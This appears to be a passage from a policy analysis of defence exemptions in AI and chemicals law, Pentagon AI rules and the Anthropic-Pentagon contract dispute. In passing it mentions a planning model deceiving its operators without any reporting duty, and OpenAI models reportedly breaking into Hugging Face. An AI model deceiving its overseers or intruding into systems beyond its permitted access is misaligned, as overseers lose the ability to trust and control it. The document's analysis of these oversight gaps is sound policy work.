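Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. It would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued.

Section 3 of Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have excluded federal government institutions. It would also have excluded any product, service or activity "under the direction or control of" the Minister of National Defence, the director of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the chief of the Communications Security Establishment, which intercepts foreign communications (Deeth Williams Wall, *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27*, 2023). The cabinet could have added other officials by regulation.

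Because the first exclusion already covered the departments, the second mattered mainly for their suppliers. It was an actor exclusion, based on who directed the work, so it would have exempted even a military hospital's diagnostic software for civilian patients, which the EU Act covers. A Canadian company that built a targeting system for a foreign army would still have been subject to the Canadian act, because no Canadian official directed the work.

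The words "direction or control" would have caused arguments about adapted models. A company that trained the defence-only model to the minister's specifications would probably have been exempt from the start, but a company that built a military version at its own expense to sell later would have been covered at least until a sale. The original developer of a commercial model would have kept its duties for that model even after the Canadian army took a copy, because the minister would have controlled only the copy.

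A witness before a parliamentary committee objected to the exclusion, arguing that unpredictable and opaque AI could be extremely dangerous for civilians in war (transcript on openparliament.ca). The witness asked Parliament to make clear that existing laws governed the exempt uses. The Assembly of First Nations, which represents Indigenous communities, called the exemption "chilling", according to OpenMedia's *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package*. The Assembly also worried that AI could worsen ethnic profiling.

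### Chemicals in the EU

REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, dates from 2006. It requires companies that make or import substances in quantity to test them and register them with the European Chemicals Agency. It also restricts dangerous substances and requires authorisation for some uses. The European Defence Agency, an EU body that coordinates military cooperation, says REACH applies to the defence sector too. Article 2(3) originally let member states grant exemptions "in specific cases for certain substances" where defence interests required it.

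REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, covers an explosives manufacturer by default, whereas the AI Act lets suppliers judge for themselves whether they are exempt. The British Ministry of Defence's *MOD REACH Exemption Process Guide* (2014) told suppliers to register a substance unless the minister had granted an exemption.

In 2015, nearly all European Defence Agency governments agreed on a code of conduct for exemptions. They promised the highest possible standards of safety and traceability, and minimum standards that would make exempt substances as safe as REACH would. Under the code, an exemption therefore replaces the ordinary procedure with a military one but still requires safety. The agency's pages *Germany*, *Romania* and *Belgium* show how differently governments have applied Article 2(3).

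| Country | Who decides | How long an exemption lasts | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Defence ministry | Usually one project, for a set amount of the substance | 30 granted by November 2023 |
| Romania | Defence ministry, which then informs the environment ministry | One year, with extensions on request | 7 in force, 26 expired and 10 refused by July 2026 |
| Belgium | Defence and environment ministers together | Five years, then a new risk assessment | None granted by November 2023 |

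In Germany, the contractor applies to the armed forces' procurement office, which checks the application and adds a safety assessment. A second military office reviews both before the ministry decides. Applicants ask for exemption from particular duties, such as registration, and by 2023 none had asked for exemption from the whole regulation. Romania does not allow requests for full exemption, and its officials can inspect an exempt company without warning.

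Romania's ten refusals are good evidence that officials check the applications, although the stated reason, non-compliance with the national procedure, may cover incomplete paperwork as well as unsafe plans. The Belgian record is harder to interpret because the two-minister rule and the €750 fee may have deterred applicants, or Belgian suppliers may have had little need for exemptions.

Case-by-case rules can also allow broad exemptions. *Defence exemption certificates* (2012), a schedule to Britain's rules for enforcing REACH, lets the minister exempt a whole category of people for an unlimited period, but each exemption requires a written certificate that identifies whom it covers.

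### The EU loosens its exemption

In 2026 the EU broadened the REACH exemption. The European Commission had proposed the change in June 2025, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine led governments to rearm. It argued that member states had used the exemption too restrictively for the defence industry's needs, partly because Article 2(3) was limited to specific cases and partly because of the 2015 code. Several governments and companies had complained that the exemption was too narrow. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, citing urgency.

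The compromise text that the Council of the European Union sent to Parliament in June 2026 removes the words "in specific cases for certain substances" and lets member states exempt substances wherever this is "necessary in the interests of defence". Parliamentary committees had wanted a stricter test requiring exemptions to be "demonstrably necessary and proportionate" (European Parliament, *Defence readiness and facilitating defence investments and conditions for defence industry*). The regulation appeared in the EU's official journal on 3 November (Europalov, *Forsvarsberedskap og tilrettelegging av forsvarsinvesteringer knyttet til farlige stoffer*, 2026). Under its recitals, governments may grant exemptions only where they can justify them as necessary, and are to balance defence needs against health and the environment.

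The amendment weakens REACH as a model for AI law because it shows that governments under military pressure may find case-by-case exemptions too slow. A member state could now exempt a whole class of explosives at once. Unlike the AI Act, however, REACH still does not exclude defence. A government must decide to grant an exemption and be able to show that it is necessary, and suppliers remain covered until the exemption is granted.

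### US environmental statutes

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), the American hazardous-waste law, requires federal agencies to follow federal, state and local rules. The President may exempt an agency's waste facility if doing so is "in the paramount interest of the United States". According to OpenJurist's *42 USC 6961*, an exemption lasts at most a year, and the President must make a new determination to renew it. Lack of money can justify an exemption only if the President specifically asked Congress for the funds and Congress did not provide them. Every January the President must report to Congress the past year's exemptions and the reasons for them.

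The Clean Air Act gives the President a similar power to exempt federal sources of air pollution, again for a year at a time and with a report to Congress, though the President cannot waive its standards for new sources. It also lets the President exempt categories of uniquely military property, such as weapons, aircraft and vehicles, but requires the President to reconsider the need every three years. Congress evidently thought that annual decisions about each site would not suit equipment that is mobile and numerous.

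The "paramount interest" that justifies an exemption need not be military. In October 1980, President Jimmy Carter used the Clean Air Act power, together with similar powers in other statutes, to exempt Fort Allen in Puerto Rico for a year because the government wanted to house Haitian and Cuban refugees there quickly. Ronald Reagan renewed the exemption in 1981.

The best-known use of the RCRA power concerned a secret Air Force site near Groom Lake in Nevada, known as Area 51. Former workers and widows of workers sued in 1994, alleging that the Air Force had burned toxic waste there in open pits. In September 1995, President Bill Clinton exempted the site from any waste rule that would require disclosing classified information about it to unauthorised people. Other hazardous-waste rules still applied to the site. Clinton and later presidents renewed the exemption repeatedly.

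For a secret AI model, Clinton's exemption is a more useful precedent than Article 2(3) of the AI Act because it removed only the Air Force's duty to disclose secrets and kept its duty to handle waste properly. But the remaining duty could help people only if somebody with access to the secrets could enforce it. The workers gained little from it because a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case in 1998, finding that a trial would have risked revealing state secrets.

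### A case-by-case rule for the defence-only model

If a legislature replaced its military exclusion with a rule of this kind, the company that trains the defence-only model would have the ordinary duties unless it obtained an exemption. As in Germany, the company would apply for the exemption and the defence ministry would confirm the military need. A ministry that trained the model with its own staff would have to apply for an exemption only if the law bound government departments, as RCRA does.

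The application would name each duty the company wanted to avoid and explain why. The company would have a good case for not publishing a summary of the training data, which might reveal intelligence sources. An exemption from protecting the weights would be much harder to justify, because protecting them is in the army's own interest. Secrecy would not be a reason to skip testing either, because the company could give the results to officials with security clearances.

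The confidential file would therefore list the model's size, planned training computation and test results so far, where its weights are stored, and who can access them. It would also describe what the company would do in place of each waived duty. One possible standard, drawn from the code of conduct for REACH, is that each substitute should be as safe as the duty it replaces. For example, a company excused from reporting incidents to a civilian regulator could report them to a cleared inspector.

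Who decides would matter more than the form of the application. If the defence ministry decided alone, as in Romania, it would be judging its own project. Ministry designation in South Korea would have the same weakness. Belgium's rule would require a second minister to agree, who for AI could be the minister responsible for the civilian AI regulator. EU governments would probably insist on deciding for themselves instead of leaving the decision to the Commission, given the treaty's rule on national security.

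Romania's one-year limit would closely match the training time, which would be about 347 days with the 10,000 chips assumed in the South Korean example. An exemption that began on the first day of training would expire about 18 days after training ended. The company would therefore have to apply for renewal when it had a finished model to test, but before soldiers depended on it. A five-year exemption like Belgium's would continue well into the model's use without another review.

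Germany's limit on quantity is harder to apply to AI. An exemption could cover one training run of up to 1.3×10^26 operations and require a new application for anything beyond that, but the army could still fine-tune the model extensively without a new review. The exemption would also have to end when the model's purpose changed, for instance when the army connected a planning assistant to weapons or passed the model to the police.

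If a developer adapts its own model for defence, it would seek an exemption only for the defence version and keep all its duties for the commercial one. If a contractor adapts the model, the rule would have no effect under most of these laws, because the contractor has no threshold duties and so would have no reason to apply for an exemption.

### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that applying for an exemption creates a record, which a secret programme must avoid. Even a list of exemptions could reveal to an enemy which company was training a large model. Governments already manage this risk for chemicals and waste. Romania classifies its decision-making procedure but publishes how many exemptions it has granted, and Clinton's exemption named a site without describing the work there. For AI, even a yearly total might reveal too much if a country had only one such model,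 so a small country might have to report privately to a parliamentary committee.

Delay is a stronger objection than it was before the EU loosened REACH. Applications burden both companies and governments, according to a document in the archive ToxicDocs, and an army at war could not wait for two ministries to examine every new version of a model. But legislators can make an exception for emergencies, as France does. It normally requires applications for chemical exemptions to go to both the defence and environment ministers, but not in operational emergencies, according to EcoMundo's *Defence exemption*. There would also be few ordinary applications. Germany had granted only 30 exemptions in the first 16 years after REACH took effect, and far fewer organisations train models above 10^26 operations than use regulated chemicals. If an exemption covered a project, the company could update the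 model without applying each time.

A more fundamental objection is that a factory differs from a weapon system. Toxic smoke from an arms factory harms its neighbours just as smoke from a paint factory does, so civilian rules make sense for both. But a weapon is meant to do harm, and a civilian regulator has no expertise in deciding how much is acceptable. The category exemptions in the Clean Air Act show that Congress took the difference between sites and equipment seriously.

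This is a good reason not to ask a civilian regulator whether a targeting model is accurate enough for combat, but a weaker reason to waive the duties in laws with compute thresholds. Many of those duties concern dangers that the army also wants to avoid, such as theft of the weights or loss of control over the model. The people at risk from these dangers are more like the factory's neighbours. The comparison with REACH is also closer than it first appears, because REACH covers the chemicals in ammunition as well as those that factories use to make ordinary goods.

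Finally, critics could argue that exemptions would become automatic. The repeated renewals for Groom Lake support this, and so does Britain's power to exempt whole categories of people without a time limit. Still, an official must sign even a routine renewal, whereas a company can rely on Article 2(3) of the AI Act without an official signing anything. Under RCRA, Congress also learns of each renewal the following January.

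## What governs military models where these laws do not apply

Armed forces have their own rules for AI, as defenders of the military exclusions point out. Emanuele Gambula, for example, cited European procurement and certification standards. The American rules are the easiest to examine because the Pentagon publishes many of them. They require serious testing of autonomous weapons, but a general duty to assess the department's main AI systems does not take full effect until 2028. The department has to share little of what the tests find with anyone outside it.

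### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on AI in weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an internal order numbered Directive 3000.09. It binds the whole department, which can change it without a vote in Congress. The directive covers autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

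Both kinds must pass realistic tests, including a search for unexpected behaviour. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. Some defensive systems are exempt from this approval, such as a supervised gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a base.

A modified autonomous weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, mission or targets differ substantially from those the officials approved. This rule applies regardless of how much computation the change took, so even the small fine-tune in the contractor example could mean an autonomous drone needs a new review.

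But the directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or anything else that is not a weapon system, so it does not cover a model that plans cyberattacks or summarises intelligence. A program that ranks targets for an officer may count as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, for which the directive requires tests but not senior approval. If the program is not part of a weapon, the directive does not require tests either.

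The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a loophole, and cited a department spokesperson's 2019 statement that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. The department introduced the review in 2012, so it went unused for at least its first six years.

The 2023 requirements may not last. President Trump ordered the department to update the directive by 3 September 2026 and review it every year in NSPM-11, his June 2026 memorandum on national-security AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) warned that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare.

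### What Congress has required

The 2026 version of Congress's annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) contains the closest military equivalent to a duty to evaluate models. The provision, reprinted in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), requires the Pentagon to write a standard framework for assessing AI models by 1 June 2027. The framework must cover performance, testing, documentation, security and compliance with ethical principles. The Pentagon must then use it to assess all its "major" AI systems by 1 January 2028.

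A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, it supports the department's operations or other functions, and it is connected to an information system whose failure or compromise would do serious harm. Systems still in research or testing do not count. If only 300 intelligence officers used the contractor's fine-tuned model to choose targets, the department would have no duty under section 1533 to assess it by the deadline.

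Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (*The NDAA*, 2026) object that the most powerful systems may be available to only a few users. They also note that Congress set no minimum standard of performance, and compare this with the discretion that California and New York give developers. The comparison is fair, but the state laws require large developers to publish the methods they choose. Section 1533 requires the department to brief the congressional defence committees on its progress, but not on assessment findings.

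Section 1513 of the same NDAA requires a framework to protect AI systems against insider threats, tampering and poisoned training data, and the department must apply it to contractors through its procurement rules. This resembles the EU duty to protect a model's weights, but the department must weigh the security benefits against how much the framework would slow development. Section 6602 requires each intelligence agency to track the safety, lawfulness and effectiveness of its AI, and section 6603 calls for risk-based standards for testing it, according to Lawfare.

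Section 1535 creates a committee of senior officials to plan for much more advanced AI. Its report to Congress, due on 31 January 2027, must include a policy for evaluating such systems and reducing their risks. The deadline for setting up the committee was 1 April 2026, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that it existed.

### The 2026 strategy

The AI strategy of the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, runs counter to these rules. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) instructed its staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Under the memorandum, new commercial models should reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. A model released on 1 January 2027 would therefore be in use four months before the assessment framework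 is due and eleven months before the deadline for the assessments.

The memorandum also lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that slow the adoption of AI. It sets up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board therefore cannot waive section 1533. It is less clear whether it could waive parts of Directive 3000.09. The directive is not a statute, but it reserves waivers of the senior review to the Deputy Secretary.

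Section 1061 of the 2026 NDAA requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of waiving the directive. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon concerned and how long the waiver should last, though details can go in a classified annex. An earlier NDAA requires yearly reports until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys.

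### The law of war and allied principles

Outside the United States, the rule that binds the most countries is Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, must determine whether international law would prohibit its use. Every EU country and South Korea are parties to the protocol. The United States is not a party, but Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever the department buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

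Article 36 reviews assess whether a weapon is lawful, and a weapon can be lawful even if its software is easy to steal or often fails. It is uncertain when a foundation model counts as a means or method of warfare. A model that selects targets probably does, but one that drafts supply orders does not. Article 36 does not require a state to publish its review or show it to anyone else.

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. They are political commitments without legal penalties. NATO later set up a review board to turn them into practical standards, but the principles do not require governments to submit their models to it.

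The European Defence Agency's white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, published in May 2025, is even further from being binding law. It discusses standards, testing and ethics for military AI and makes recommendations to governments and industry, but the agency cannot make governments follow them. A ministry could bind a supplier to the recommendations by writing them into a contract, but it could also waive them.

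### The duties side by side

The table compares four duties in the civilian laws with the nearest rules for the US armed forces.

| Duty | Civilian example | Closest US military rule | Who outside the department is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | The EU Act requires testing, including adversarial testing, above 10^25 operations | Realistic tests of weapons; assessments of major AI systems due by 2028 | Congress, about progress on the assessments |
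| Incident reporting | California requires reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days | Contractors report cyber incidents to the department; no general duty for AI models | Nobody routinely |
| Notice to an outside body | The EU Act requires notice to the Commission when a model will cross the threshold | Yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons and notices of waivers | Congressional defence committees |
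| Publication | California requires a transparency report for each new frontier model | None for individual models | The public sees the rules and the testing office's yearly report on major programmes |

Testing is the strongest part of the military rules. For weapons, Directive 3000.09 sets stricter testing requirements than any of the civilian laws. It requires tests of the finished system in realistic conditions, including an enemy trying to defeat it, while the civilian laws mostly concern the model before anyone knows how soldiers will use it.

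Incident reporting is the largest gap. Contractors must tell the department within 72 hours about cyber incidents affecting sensitive military information, which might include the theft of model weights. The armed forces investigate serious accidents under their general safety rules. But if a planning model deceived its operators and nobody was hurt, none of these rules would clearly require a report.

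A draft of the 2027 NDAA would narrow this gap. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also turn the directive's review process into law, so the department could no longer abolish it on its own. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check the systems, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to put such safeguards in the act.

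None of the American military rules depends on how much computation was used to train a model. A company that trained the defence-only model for the Pentagon would not have to notify Congress of the training run. Section 1533 would require an assessment only if the finished model became part of a major system. The 2024 White House framework, which Trump has rescinded, would have regulated high-impact uses of the model even if few people used it.

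### Whether the tests meet defence standards

Even when the department tests a foundation model, it may use the wrong kind of test. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that AI companies have replaced the methods of safety engineering with weaker ones under similar names. Defence engineers traditionally start from a limit on acceptable risk, then assemble a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular system stays within that limit in a particular setting.

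Khlaaf and West contrast this with general capability evaluations, in which evaluators test a model on a range of tasks and infer how it will perform elsewhere. They point to aviation, where regulators approve a specific design against specific requirements and no test exists for aircraft in general. Success at puzzles is therefore poor evidence that a model can identify a tank. They similarly object that finding some harmful outputs through red-teaming does not show how often a system will fail in its actual job.

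The strictest of the four example reliability levels allows at most one failure in 10,000 uses of a safety function. Even if every trial succeeded, a tester would need about 30,000 independent trials to be 95% confident that the failure rate was that low, because 0.9999^30,000 is about 0.05. The trials would also have to resemble real operations. After substantial fine-tuning, the tester could not rely on the old results alone, because they would describe a different model.

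Khlaaf and West's main example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate foundation models for defence. They write that the task force chose capability evaluations over traditional defence methods, and that the Pentagon followed it with a unit for rapid experimentation. They also cite the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, who did not recommend commercial models for operational use because of their security vulnerabilities.

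The Pentagon's rules address part of this criticism. Directive 3000.09 requires tests of the whole weapon in realistic conditions, which is close to what Khlaaf and West want. Section 1533, which Congress passed eight months after their paper appeared, requires assessment levels based on the risk of the final use. Neither provision helps much with a general assistant that has fewer than 500 users and is not part of a weapon. The 2026 strategy treats delay as the greater danger. That might justify using an imperfect system in an emergency, but it does not show that the system works.

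Khlaaf and West also undervalue general evaluations, which can test for dangerous abilities that a safety case might omit. A safety case for a logistics program, for example, might not cover whether its model could break into other computers. Khlaaf and West treat claims about models' autonomy and ability to inflict harm as speculative, a view that became harder to defend after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. An army needs both general evaluations and tests for specific uses. Applying the EU's evaluation duties to military models would mainly supply general evaluations, and so would not meet Khlaaf and West's standard.

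### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier's contract may limit how an army uses a model when no safety law or military rule does. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national-security customers but still barred them from using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

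The first restriction was stricter than the Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, which lets the department build and use lethal autonomous weapons if they pass the required tests and reviews.

The January strategy made a conflict likely by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services within 180 days. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Amodei would not accept the phrase because American law permits the kind of domestic surveillance Anthropic wanted to prevent.

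On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The risk finding covered Claude in military systems regardless of who had put it there, so a contractor that had built a product on Claude would have had to find another model.

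Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the department had used two different laws to designate it a risk. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as retaliation against the company. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the other, which relied on a 2018 law on federal supply-chain security. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk. It also accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Because the appeals court upheld the second designation, the California ruling did not restore Anthropic's access to military systems.

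Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

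The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and the court could rehear this one and still rule for the Pentagon.

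### What a contract can do, and what a safety law would have done

The dispute shows that a supplier's terms offer little protection if the customer can switch to another supplier. Constantin reports that by 10 September, before the appeals court had ruled, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said the department needed software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way". A supplier that accepts the standard term gives up the right to impose limits stricter than the law. NSPM-11 adds to the pressure on suppliers by directing agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" contrary to the administration's policy, according to Crowell & Moring.

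Contracts still have some value. Anthropic was able to withhold its agreement to the two uses, and the dispute made the Pentagon's demands public. But even if Anthropic won in court, the Pentagon would not have to accept its terms. It could remove the risk designation and still buy from a competitor.

A frontier safety law without a military exclusion would not have settled the argument. California's SB 53, for example, regulates disclosure, not whether an army may use a model for surveillance or let it choose targets. A large developer could try to write a restriction on military use into its safety framework, which it must follow. However, the developer can amend the framework, and a conflicting federal contract could remove the duty to follow it.

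Constantin argues that a European company in the same position would have no regulator to turn to, because of the AI Act's military exclusion. This is partly right. Without the exclusion, the Act's bans, such as the one on untargeted scraping of faces, could limit some surveillance by intelligence agencies, but they do not cover every form of mass surveillance or prohibit autonomous weapons. The duties that begin at 10^25 operations also would not have given the developer a right to veto a customer's lawful use.

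Evaluation results could still have informed the dispute. If tests showed that a model often mistook civilians for soldiers, the Pentagon would have found it harder to justify using the model in an autonomous weapon. Such results would have mattered less to the argument about surveillance, because a more accurate model might make mass surveillance more effective.

Congress could decide these questions by legislating directly on military use. The Senate committee's draft would prohibit AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association notes that the draft's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other bills from Democratic senators.
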